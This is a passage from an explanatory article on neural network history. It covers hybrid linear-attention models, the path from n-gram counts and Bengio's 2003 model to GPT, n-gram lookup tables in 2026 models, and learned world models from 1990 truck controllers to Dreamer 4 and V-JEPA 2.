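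The most obvious reason to use such layers is that they save memory. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer in a model of this size stores 128 to 512 megabytes, depending on the variant, and a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte. Merrill and colleagues argue that hybrids are also more capable, because fast weights can keep track of a changing state. For example, a network can easily decide whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s if it flips the sign of a stored number at every 1. Ordinary Gated DeltaNet can't flip the sign this way because it multiplies the content stored at the current key by 1 − β, which is never negative, but the Olmo version uses 1 − 2β, which can be negative.

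In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) proves that a hybrid has an advantage on a task that combines tracking with retrieval. The model reads a string of bits and then a position, and must report the bit at that position, flipped if the string has an odd number of 1s. For 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the number of 1s is odd, so the answer is 1. One Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve the task directly.

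Gated DeltaNet alone needs a state of at least n − 1 bits for a string of n bits, because it has to compress the string before it receives the position of the bit to retrieve. Attention alone can retrieve the bit, but to count the 1s it has to write out intermediate steps, and the number of steps grows as a power of the string's length. The proof assumes fixed-precision numbers and shows what a model could do with suitable weights, not whether training would find them. Olmo Hybrid's lower loss on ordinary text is stronger evidence of a practical benefit, though it does not show that better tracking is the cause.

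### Who looks up and who asks

In the hybrids that researchers have studied, full softmax attention does most of the long-range retrieval. Qiao and colleagues trained small models, mostly with about 0.2 billion parameters or fewer, that alternated full attention with one of several kinds of layer that needed less computation. Performance on long documents hardly changed when they limited these lighter layers to about the latest 2,000 tokens, even when the layers were Gated DeltaNet, but it fell severely when they limited full attention in the same way. With enough training, all the hybrids performed similarly, including one whose lighter layers covered only 128 tokens at a time.

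On this evidence, a fast-weight memory might be an elaborate substitute for a short window. Qiao and colleagues also found that wide windows slow learning. If a window of 2,048 tokens already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next word, training puts little pressure on full attention to look further back. Part of Olmo Hybrid's gain on long texts might therefore come from removing Olmo 3's wide windows rather than from what replaced them. Experiments on models with a small fraction of Olmo's parameters can't settle this.

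In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (November 2026) found another function for the fast weights. They gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They mostly studied Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by a softmax layer. When they removed all the layers above different points in the network, retrieval stayed at chance until the remaining layers included one particular softmax layer, which they call the reader.

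They then recorded the output of the Gated DeltaNet block just below the reader as the model answered a question about "banana", and inserted it as the model answered one about "ginger". The model gave the value for "banana" 99 per cent of the time. Doing the same with any other block had no effect. So the linear layers determine which item to look up, and the softmax layer retrieves its value.

Deleting that block reduced the reader's attention to the correct pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers made up for the loss. Smaller models had no such backup, and the accuracy of Qwen3.5-0.8B fell to 0.13. Deleting the first block of Qwen3.5-9B, which preserves the identity of each token, left almost no correct answers. A linear formula applied to each token separately could replace that block, so the block's memory was not needed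 for this task.

The same division of labour appeared in IBM's Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2 and has only four softmax layers among 40. Zeng and colleagues replaced the block that forms the query in Granite with the one from Qwen and restored accuracy to between 0.92 and 0.94 without retraining either model, even though two companies had trained the models separately with different update rules. This is compatible with the finding of Qiao and colleagues, since forming a query from a short question does not require a long memory. But the result comes from an artificial task with eight pairs, and the linear layers may serve other purposes in ordinary text.

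### The case for keeping attention

Exact recall remains the main weakness of fast weights. Each head in Olmo Hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers has keys with 96 entries, so it can hold 96 associations without interference. The 30 heads in a layer can together hold 2,880, but a text of 32,000 tokens can easily contain more. The gates and the delta rule help select what the memory keeps, but with any update rule, this selection happens before a later question reveals which detail is needed.

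The Chinese company MiniMax used Lightning attention, a form of linear attention, in seven of every eight layers of a 456-billion-parameter model in January 2025, but returned to full attention in every layer with its M2 model that October. Its engineers explained that the hybrid had matched full attention on common benchmarks, but that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear only at larger scale. They also found the supporting software immature, including for reusing the stored state when many requests begin with the same text. Lightning attention has a fixed rate of decay and no delta rule, so newer designs may not have the same problems with reasoning, though such weaknesses would also be hard to notice in them on standard tests.

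DeepSeek also kept softmax attention in V4 and compressed the stored text instead. The store still grows with the text, but far more slowly, and the model can compare its query with separate entries rather than with one sum. This weakens the argument that handling long texts is practical only with fast weights. It leaves intact the argument from Merrill and colleagues that fast weights allow computations that require many intermediate steps with attention.

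## How did predicting the next word become the basis of GPT?

What a neural network learns depends on its training task as well as on components such as mixtures of experts, residual connections, attention and fast weights. OpenAI's GPT models and most other large language models are trained to predict the next token of a text. This approach combines two older ideas. Mathematicians were predicting text from its context by 1913, and in the 1980s researchers began to represent concepts as learned patterns of numbers. Neural networks combined the two at a useful size around 2000, but simple tables of word counts remained the usual choice for another decade.

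### Counting what comes next

*A History of Large Language Models* recounts that in 1913 Andrey Markov analysed Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* on the assumption that each item in a text depends only on the few before it. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated artificial English from tables of letter and word frequencies. Soon afterwards he had people guess the next letter of a text to measure how predictable English is.

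The n-gram model grew out of this work and became the standard tool. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A trigram model uses counts to predict each word from the two before it. If "in the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "bedroom" follows it 5 times, the model gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.5 per cent after "in the".

Most possible word sequences never occur in the training text, however large it is. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) used news text with a vocabulary of 17,964 words, which allows 5.8 trillion different three-word sequences, or trigrams. The 14 million words of training text could contain at most one in 400,000 of them. N-gram models therefore combine the frequency of a trigram with the frequencies of its last two words and its last word alone, and give the trigram more weight when its first two words often occur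 together.

Blending avoids probabilities of zero, but the model still ignores everything beyond the last few words. It also treats all words as unrelated, so the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom" teaches it nothing about dogs or rooms.

### A family tree in 576 connections

A distributed representation addresses the second weakness by representing each concept as a pattern over many units. A weight change that stores a fact about one concept then also affects concepts with similar patterns, whereas in a network with one unit per concept, what the network learns about one concept does not carry over to others. In earlier demonstrations, the experimenters had chosen suitable patterns by hand. Hinton (1986) used backpropagation to learn them in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*.

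The data described two families, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and the same family tree structure. Twelve types of relationship, such as father, aunt and nephew, yielded 104 facts. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to switch on the output unit for everyone who fitted, such as Colin's two aunts for "Colin" and "aunt".

The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so nothing in it indicated that any two people were alike. The person units fed a group of 6 hidden units, and the relationship units fed another 6. These 12 hidden units fed a central layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which in turn fed 24 output units. The network had 576 connections.

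Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, with 1,500 passes through the data, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting weights. The network got all four right the first time and three the second. Eight answers are very little evidence, but the weights also showed that the network had learned features that none of the facts stated. One of the six units for people separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

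Most of the other units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as their Italian counterpart, and facts about one family helped the network make predictions about the other. Hinton was initially surprised that none of the six units encoded sex. The likely reason is that the relationship already determines the sex of the answer, and one of the relationship units encoded that. The network had learned only the features that were useful for its predictions.

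### The neural language model of 2003

The family-tree network already predicted a third term from two others, but it did not use running text. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 recurrent network learned to predict the next word in short artificial sentences. Its internal states came to separate nouns from verbs, and living things from objects, although nobody had labelled the words.

In the mid-1990s Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil trained a network to predict the next character of newspaper text in order to compress it. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a character that the model gave probability p. A character given a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one given 1/16 takes 4, so better prediction makes the file smaller. The network compressed text well but was very slow.

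Bengio and colleagues, who had presented a first version of their model in 2000, cite all three of these predecessors. Their aim was to learn the statistics of real text on a large scale. The model stores a vector of m numbers for each word in a table C. To predict a word, it looks up the vectors of the previous n − 1 words, joins them end to end into one long list x, and computes

y = b + W x + U tanh(d + H x)
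P(next word is i) = softmax_i(y)

H and d produce the hidden layer, and U turns the hidden layer into one score for each word in the vocabulary. W optionally connects the word vectors directly to the scores, and b gives each word a base score. The model uses the same table C at every position, unlike the family-tree network, which had separate units for people and relationships.

Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors together with all the other weights. Words with similar roles, such as "cat" and "dog", should end up with similar vectors, and similar inputs produce similar probabilities. If six words in the bedroom sentence each have one close substitute, training on that sentence also makes 63 others more likely.

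Bengio and colleagues tested the model on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts (800,000 words for training), and on 14 million words of Associated Press news. The network for the news text took the previous five words as input, represented each word as a vector of 100 numbers, and had 60 hidden units and about 12 million parameters. Five passes through the data took about three weeks on 40 processors.

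The table gives perplexities on text outside the training set. A perplexity of 109 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 109 equally likely words.

| Model | Brown corpus | News text |
|---|---|---|
| Blended trigram model | 336 | 132 |
| Best n-gram model | 312 | 117 |
| Neural network alone | 276 | – |
| Neural network averaged with trigram model | 252 | 109 |

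Averaging the network's probabilities with those of a trigram model gave the best result on both collections. Since this helped, the two models must have made different errors. On the Brown corpus, the network outperformed the n-gram models even without averaging, and it made better use of context. Using four previous words instead of two lowered a smaller network's perplexity from 293 to 279, but lowered a standard n-gram model's only from 323 to 321.

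The combined model's advantage was smaller with more data. Its perplexity was 19 per cent below that of the best n-gram model on the Brown corpus, but only 7 per cent below on the news text, which was 17 times as long. Longer training would probably have widened the gap on the news text, because the network showed no sign of overfitting when its five passes ended, so the smaller advantage did not necessarily mean that counting would catch up.

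### Why n-grams lasted another decade

Counting word sequences takes little computation, and in 2007 Google researchers built n-gram tables from up to 2 trillion words. The 2003 network, at the speed it ran on its 40 processors, would have needed about 1,600 years to go through that much text once. *A History of Large Language Models* quotes a 2010 paper in which Mikolov and others doubted that there had been any significant progress over simple n-grams. It also quotes Mnih and Teh, who wrote in 2012 that neural models predicted better but remained far less common because training took weeks even on moderate amounts of text.

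The bottleneck was the output layer. An n-gram model can look up the probability of one word, while the network has to score all 17,964 words in its vocabulary before it can calculate the probability of any of them. In the news model, this step accounted for 99.7 per cent of the arithmetic.

Bengio and colleagues already suggested shortcuts. One arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so that the model reaches a word through about 14 two-way decisions instead of computing 17,964 scores. Another uses a small sample of words to estimate part of the gradient. The exact gradient raises the score of the correct word and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to its probability, and the sample is enough to estimate the lowering. A variant of the model trained 100 times as fast with this method. Mnih and Teh later trained networks to distinguish the real next word from a few randomly drawn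 ones.

The 2010 paper by Mikolov and others also replaced the fixed window of previous words with a recurrent network. In 2013 Mikolov's group at Google introduced word2vec, a simpler model with no hidden layer. It predicted a word from its neighbours on both sides, or the neighbours from the word. Word2vec could not generate text or estimate how likely a sentence was, but it could learn word vectors from billions of words. These vectors also captured relations between words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen".

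Researchers used such vectors as ready-made inputs for many other language programs. Collobert and Weston had shown in 2008 that a network derived from the 2003 model could be used for several language tasks. But a table of vectors has only one entry for "bank", whether the text is about money or rivers. Hinton had noted in 1986 that a network can't interpret such words one at a time and needs the whole phrase or sentence. Recurrent language models take context into account, since their state depends on all the preceding words. By 2016 Google had trained large LSTM language models on about a billion words of news, and they predicted text far better than n-grams. These models were the benchmark for the sparse mixture of experts that Google researchers presented in 2017.

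### What GPT added

OpenAI's first GPT, in 2018, was a transformer with 117 million parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in several thousand unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled examples for each task, such as answering questions. GPT-2, a year later, could often perform tasks without the further training. If a user added "TL;DR:" to the end of an article, for example, the model continued with a summary, because a summary tends to follow those letters on the web. GPT-3 (2020) could perform many tasks given a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

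| | 2003 network (news text) | GPT-3 (2020) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12 million | 175 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Training text | 14 million words, five times | 300 billion tokens | 33 trillion tokens |
| Context | 5 words | 2,048 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Numbers per word or token vector | 100 | 12,288 | 7,168 |
| Vocabulary | 17,964 | 50,257 | about 128,000 |

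All three models learned by raising the probability of the word or token that actually came next. *A History of Large Language Models* therefore sees no conceptual difference between the way Bengio's group trained its model and the way developers train the largest models today. That is fair as a description of the objective, but the network, the text and the use of the model all changed. (Researchers have also rerun the 2003 design on modern hardware.)

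The 2003 network used nearly all its arithmetic to score the vocabulary and hardly any to interpret the context. In V4-Pro, scoring the vocabulary takes about 0.9 billion multiplications per token, or 2 per cent of the roughly 49 billion implied by its active parameter count. The model uses most of the rest to interpret the preceding text.

To keep the vocabulary small in their 2003 work, Bengio and colleagues also replaced proper nouns in the news text with one symbol, rare words with another, and numbers with special symbols before training. This removed much of the text's information, so their network could never learn which city is the capital of France. GPT models instead split unusual words into pieces, which keeps names and figures in the text. Because the model has to predict them, training rewards it for storing facts.

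The biggest change was in how language models were used. In 2003, they were components of speech recognisers and translation programs, where they helped choose the most plausible of several candidate sentences. In GPT, the predictor became the whole program. It can attempt any task that a user can write as the beginning of a text, so a model trained once can be used for thousands of purposes. Before 2018, researchers had already reused what language models learned, but word2vec provided only a table of vectors for reuse, while GPT provided the entire network.

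### One token or several

Next-token prediction is still the dominant objective for pretraining, the long first phase of training, according to *NITP* (2026). Many developers have added multi-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the usual method. Extra modules predict tokens further ahead, so each position in the text provides several training signals instead of one. Training adds the modules' error, multiplied by a small weight, to the next-token error.

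*DeepSeek-V4* kept multi-token prediction unchanged from DeepSeek's previous generation of models. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that the method makes better use of data in some cases but has limited benefit for smaller models.

DeepSeek then dropped multi-token prediction from the main training run of its next model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company first trained the model without it, then froze the weights and trained a separate module that drafts five tokens at once for the main model to check. The main model learned in pretraining by predicting one token at a time, and predicting several only makes it generate text faster.

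### N-grams as a lookup table

N-grams returned to large models in 2026. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers waste layers recognising fixed phrases. In an example they take from earlier research, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents only the country in its first two layers when it reaches "Wales", and doesn't identify the person until the sixth. Their module, Engram, looks up such phrases in a table instead.

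Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, uses the phrase "New York City" to illustrate how Alibaba's Qwen4 performs the lookup. When it reaches "City", the model takes the last two tokens, "York City", and the last three, "New York City". There are far too many possible pairs and triples for each to have its own row, so eight formulas called hash functions turn each sequence into eight row numbers. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight. Each row holds 128 numbers, and the 16 rows together form a vector e of 2,048 numbers.

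Since e depends only on two or three tokens, it may not suit the context. Engram therefore compares it with h, the model's current vector for the token:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of its entries, σ is the logistic function, and W_K and W_V are learned matrices, as in attention. The gate α is close to 1 if the two vectors point in similar directions and close to 0 if they point in opposite directions. The model adds α · W_V e to its residual stream.

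To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. One was an ordinary mixture of experts. The other had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72 and put the 5.7 billion parameters this freed into an n-gram table. The model with the table scored higher on the multiple-choice test MMLU (60.4 versus 57.4), the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (55.9 versus 50.9) and competition mathematics (30.7 versus 28.3).

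The lookup table raised the score on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, only from 19.2 to 19.4, although one might expect it to help most with facts. The gains in reasoning fit the explanation that the table frees early layers for other work. By one measure of similarity, the fifth layer of the model with the table corresponded to about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

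Smaller experiments showed that the table can't replace the experts. The models performed best when the table had 20 to 25 per cent of the inactive parameters, and got worse beyond that. Released models have given it a somewhat larger share. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next come from *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026).

| Model | N-gram table | All other parameters | Table's share of total |
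|---|---|---|---|
| Engram test model | 5.7 billion | 21.0 billion | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | 29% |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 20.5 billion | 35 billion | 37% |

The tables are probably larger because they can be stored in cheap memory. A mixture-of-experts model can't select a layer's experts until it has processed the token up to that layer, whereas the rows of the table depend only on the text. The computer can therefore fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics processor works on earlier layers. In a test with a table of 100 billion parameters, this slowed the model by less than 3 per cent.

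It is harder to say how much the table contributes to a finished model. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash, with a third of V4-Pro's parameters, was comparable to it after pretraining. That count excludes the table, which brings the total to almost half of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek also changed the attention layers and the training data.

The n-gram models of the 1990s stored counts of what came next, while Engram's tables store vectors learned through backpropagation. But counts are returning too. *The COUNT* (2026) converts the observed frequencies of next tokens into a vector and feeds it into the network, which combines the two more closely than the averaging of 2003 did. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, used n-gram hints in a contest to train a small GPT-style model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. The hints cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, more than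 all other improvements since 2025 combined. A network has little time to learn common phrases in such a short run, so the hints would probably save much less in a training run that lasts months.

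## What became of the learned world models of 1990?

A learned world model predicts the results of actions, so a program can try an action in the model before taking it. Around 1990 several researchers trained neural networks to do this for small problems, such as reversing a truck. Programs using the same method later mastered Go and found diamonds in a video game, but its use on robots is still experimental.

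### A model that learns from what happens

The idea comes from psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could use it to try out alternatives before acting, as Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts. Early AI programs had such models, but they were written by hand and covered little more than blocks on a table. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model".

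Other researchers replaced the handwritten model with a learned one. Their programs worked in a loop:

1. The program acts, at first more or less randomly, and records each state, its action and the result.
2. A network learns to predict the result from the state and the action.
3. The program uses these predictions to improve its behaviour.
4. It acts in the real environment again and adds the new records to its data.

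The designs differ mostly in step 3. A program can backpropagate through the model to correct its controller, practise inside the model, or use the model to search through possible actions each time it has to decide.

### Correcting a controller through the model

Nguyen and Widrow (1990), in *Neural Networks for Self-Learning Control Systems*, trained a network to back a simulated trailer truck up to a loading dock without pulling forward. Four numbers described the truck's state, two for the angles of the cab and trailer and two for the trailer's position. A network called the emulator, with 25 hidden units, first learned to predict the next state from the current state and the steering signal as the truck backed up with random steering. Another network of similar size, the controller, then learned to steer.

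The controller's error is known only when the truck stops. Suppose the trailer ends up 2 metres to the left of the dock, so its position is −2, the target is 0 and the squared error is 4. According to the emulator, one more unit of steering in the last step would have moved the trailer 0.5 metres to the right. The emulator is needed to calculate this 0.5 because backpropagation works through a neural network but not through a real truck. The slope of the error with respect to the steering is then 2 × (−2) × 0.5 = −2, so gradient descent increases the steering. Backpropagation carries the error through all the earlier steps in the same way.

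Training took about 20,000 attempts in 16 lessons of increasing difficulty, and several hours on a workstation. Near the end, the trailer typically stopped within about 3 per cent of a truck length of the correct sideways position and 7 degrees of the correct angle. The task did not need a learned model, though. *A simplified neural network solution through problem decomposition* describes a hand-designed controller with two hidden units that performed as well.

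*Internal World Models and Supervised Learning* (Jordan and Rumelhart, 1991) presented the method, also called forward modelling, as a general way to train a network when an unknown system lies between its actions and the desired outcome. *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* (Jordan and Jacobs, 1989) had already applied it to balancing a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback came when the pole tipped too far or the cart reached the end of its track. The model predicted 1 divided by the time left until failure, and the controller learned to reduce that number. The controller succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, although only 15 of the 10,000 weight settings Jordan and Jacobs checked in the same region could balance the pole.

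Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) made both the model and the controller recurrent so that they could remember information missing from the current input. His pole-balancing task hid the speeds of the cart and the pole. The pole stayed up for about 25 time steps before learning, and sometimes for more than 1,000 after a few hundred trials. However, the best results came from a "perfect model", which used hand-written equations of motion, rather than from a learned one. On a simpler memory task with a learned model, 20 of 30 runs found a solution within a million time steps.

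Schmidhuber claims priority only for recurrent world models, since his 1990 paper cites earlier model networks by Paul Werbos, Jordan and others. In the same paper, he also proposed rewarding the controller for actions whose results the model predicts badly, which makes the program explore where its model is poor.

### Practising inside the model

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* introduced Dyna, a design that learns from imagined steps the same way it learns from real ones. He tested it in a 6-by-9 maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move. The world model was a table of where each move led from each square. After each real move, the program made a number of imagined ones and looked up their results in the table.

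One version of Dyna updates its estimates with the rule

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β (r + γ · max Q(y, ·) − Q(x, a))

Here Q(x, a) is the estimated value of making move a in square x, r is the reward, y is the next square, β is the learning rate, and γ, which is below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the last move before the goal gets a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The program learns roughly one more square of the route per trip from real moves alone, but imagined moves let it learn more squares before the trip ends. In the maze test, which used a closely related rule, the program generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip when it made 100 imagined moves per real one.

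Sutton also changed the maze during the test. When a new shortcut opened, only the version with an exploration bonus found it. The bonus grows with the time since the program last tried a move, so the program keeps checking parts of its model that may be out of date. These tests relied on a maze small enough to list in a table, a limit Sutton acknowledged.

### How prediction errors grow

Dyna simulated only single steps, so it never had to base one prediction on another. Longer plans require chains of predictions, in which small errors can compound.

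Suppose the angle between a cab and its trailer shrinks by 10 per cent per step when the truck drives forward and grows by 10 per cent when it reverses. A learned model gets this right except that it adds 0.01 degrees to every prediction. If it receives the true angle each time, it is always off by 0.01 degrees. If it receives its own last prediction, its error e follows the rule

e_next = a · e + 0.01

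where a is 0.9 going forward and 1.1 in reverse.

| Steps predicted ahead | Error going forward | Error in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01° | 0.01° |
| 10 | 0.07° | 0.16° |
| 50 | 0.10° | 11.6° |

Testing single predictions would not reveal the difference between the two cases. With a real network, the drift also leads to states unlike any in the training data, where each new prediction is worse. A controller that practises in the model may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

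David Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this last problem in 2018, when they revived the 1990 scheme with video as input. One network compressed each frame into a few dozen numbers, a recurrent network predicted the next set of numbers, and a very small controller chose the actions. In a car-racing game, a controller with 867 weights scored 906 on average, where 900 counts as solving the game. In a game about dodging fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the model and then moved it to the real game. Its scores there, measured in time steps survived, depended on how much randomness they had added to the model's predictions. Random play survives about 210 steps.

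| Randomness | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

With little randomness, the monsters in the model hardly fired, and the controller learned nothing useful. More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but too much made good play impossible.

### From Go to Minecraft

DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2019, plans without predicting images. It turns a board position into a vector, predicts how a move changes that vector, and estimates from each vector who will win and which moves are promising. It trains its model only on these estimates and on rewards, so the vector can leave out anything irrelevant to play. Before each move, it searches hundreds of continuations from the real position, so errors don't accumulate over a game.

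MuZero matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program, at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero searched with the exact rules and MuZero had to learn their effects. It also set a record on 57 Atari games. Sutton's maze had fewer than 54 squares to explore, while MuZero used 20 billion frames per Atari game, equal to more than ten years of play at normal speed.

The Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and others have developed since 2019, are closer to Dyna because they practise inside the model. The third version learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a long series of tasks such as cutting wood, making tools and finding iron. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first algorithm to do so from scratch without human data or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Every copy the team trained found diamonds within 100 million steps,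 or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. A simplified set of controls made the task somewhat easier.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) used 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players using a mouse and keyboard. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video from the actions, then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside its model. The recordings were demonstrations, although the Chinese magazine 世界科学 (World Science, 2026) reports in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that Dreamer 4 needed none.

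Hafner and colleagues tested their agent in 1,000 one-hour games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to find one. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games and never found a diamond. OpenAI's earlier agent, which had learned from 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks. The success rate for diamonds is low, but the comparison supports both parts of the method. Imitation worked better when it started from the video model than from Gemma 3, and practice in the video model improved the results further, most of all on the hardest steps.

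Several design choices keep errors from compounding. The network predicts the clean content of the next frame instead of the correction to a noisy one, because small flaws in the corrections add up over a long video. The system also adds a little noise to past frames so the model tolerates imperfections in its own output. The team trained the prediction part on ordinary play, without over-representing successful scenes, because otherwise the model would predict success too often.

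Recordings with known actions are scarce, but ordinary video is plentiful. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model still achieved 85 to 100 per cent of the gain from supplying all the actions, depending on the measure. This suggests that a robot's model could learn mostly from ordinary video.

### Pixels or features

Developers now follow two main routes. One is to generate the video itself. DeepMind's first Genie, in 2024, learned from recordings of platform games without any record of the players' inputs, and inferred a small set of actions from the changes between frames. Genie 3, released in 2025, creates a scene from a text description that a user can move around in for several minutes. Hafner and colleagues point out that the only controls are camera movements and one general "interact" button, and that such models still have trouble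 with the exact physics of objects. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes typical faults of generated video, in which a dog loses its collar as it runs behind a love seat, and the love seat then turns into a sofa.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers it wasteful to predict pixels. Someone who sees a glass fall expects it to break, without predicting where every splinter will land. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a vector of features, and a predictor estimates the features of a hidden part. The error is the distance between these estimates and the features an encoder computes from the full video. Training could reduce this error to zero by making the encoder give every video the same features. Meta's versions prevent this by computing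 the target features with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that gradient descent does not update directly.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. Meta then trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm and its movements. To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal, predicts the features that would result from many possible movements, makes the movement predicted to bring the arm closest to the goal, and repeats the process with a new camera image. In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, it picked up and moved a cup in 80 per cent of attempts and a box in 65 per cent, though people had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages. Choosing a movement took about 16 seconds, compared with 4 minutes when Meta planned with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia.

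That is a practical argument for features, but programs that learn to reconstruct images have also worked on robots. In 2022 a four-legged robot using an earlier version of Dreamer learned to stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. Dreamer 4 has so far only simulated a robot arm, which people controlled inside the model.

The two routes are also closer than the debate suggests. In World Science, Hafner points out that Dreamer 4 predicts in a compressed, abstract space, even though it learned that space by reconstructing pixels. MuZero did without reconstructing pixels years earlier, but it needed rewards to determine what information to keep. JEPA has no rewards to guide it, and Randall Balestriero, who has worked on it with LeCun, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the features it keeps are useful.

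### The companies and the word

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris, which raised more than 1 billion dollars in 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told an industry conference in July that large language models were a dead end. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing and medicine, but in September one of its vice-presidents would not discuss products and said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

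World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, already has a product, Marble, that generates three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces the company's next model, which produces up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path and reconstructs real places from photographs. The company also offers the model for building robot simulations.

LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). A generator that responds only to camera movements barely meets this definition. Li calls the term one of the most overloaded in AI, and LeCun calls it a buzzword. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s.

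The most serious complaint comes from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who argues in World Science that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. She worries that people will use the term to cover every gap between today's systems and AGI. One such gap is knowing how reliable one's own predictions are, which a simulator does not automatically provide. She does not dismiss the idea itself, and Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, had described rich internal models as a crucial part of human intelligence that AI seemed to lack.

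### Do language models already have one?

If prediction produces world models, language models may have acquired them from text. Hinton and others think they have. The best-known evidence comes from a small transformer from 2022 that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match.

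According to Quanta Magazine, later work found that such models are less impressive and rely on many separate rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys, and it gave nearly perfect routes. But when they closed 1 per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds. A program with a consistent map could have planned routes around the closures.

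These results are compatible, since a network can represent a board well enough to choose moves without having a model that holds up when conditions change. Both experiments also used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they provide little evidence about the largest models of 2026. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* raises an objection that does not depend on size. Playing Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be done with pen and paper, so a network's model of the game is no evidence that it has a model of the physical world.

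### How far the revival has come

Learned world models have advanced less than the other five ideas, all of which are used in released language models. They have clearly succeeded in games, where a program can practise almost without limit or learn from thousands of hours of recorded play. Commercial world models mainly generate scenes. The evidence that they work on robots comes from short laboratory tasks.

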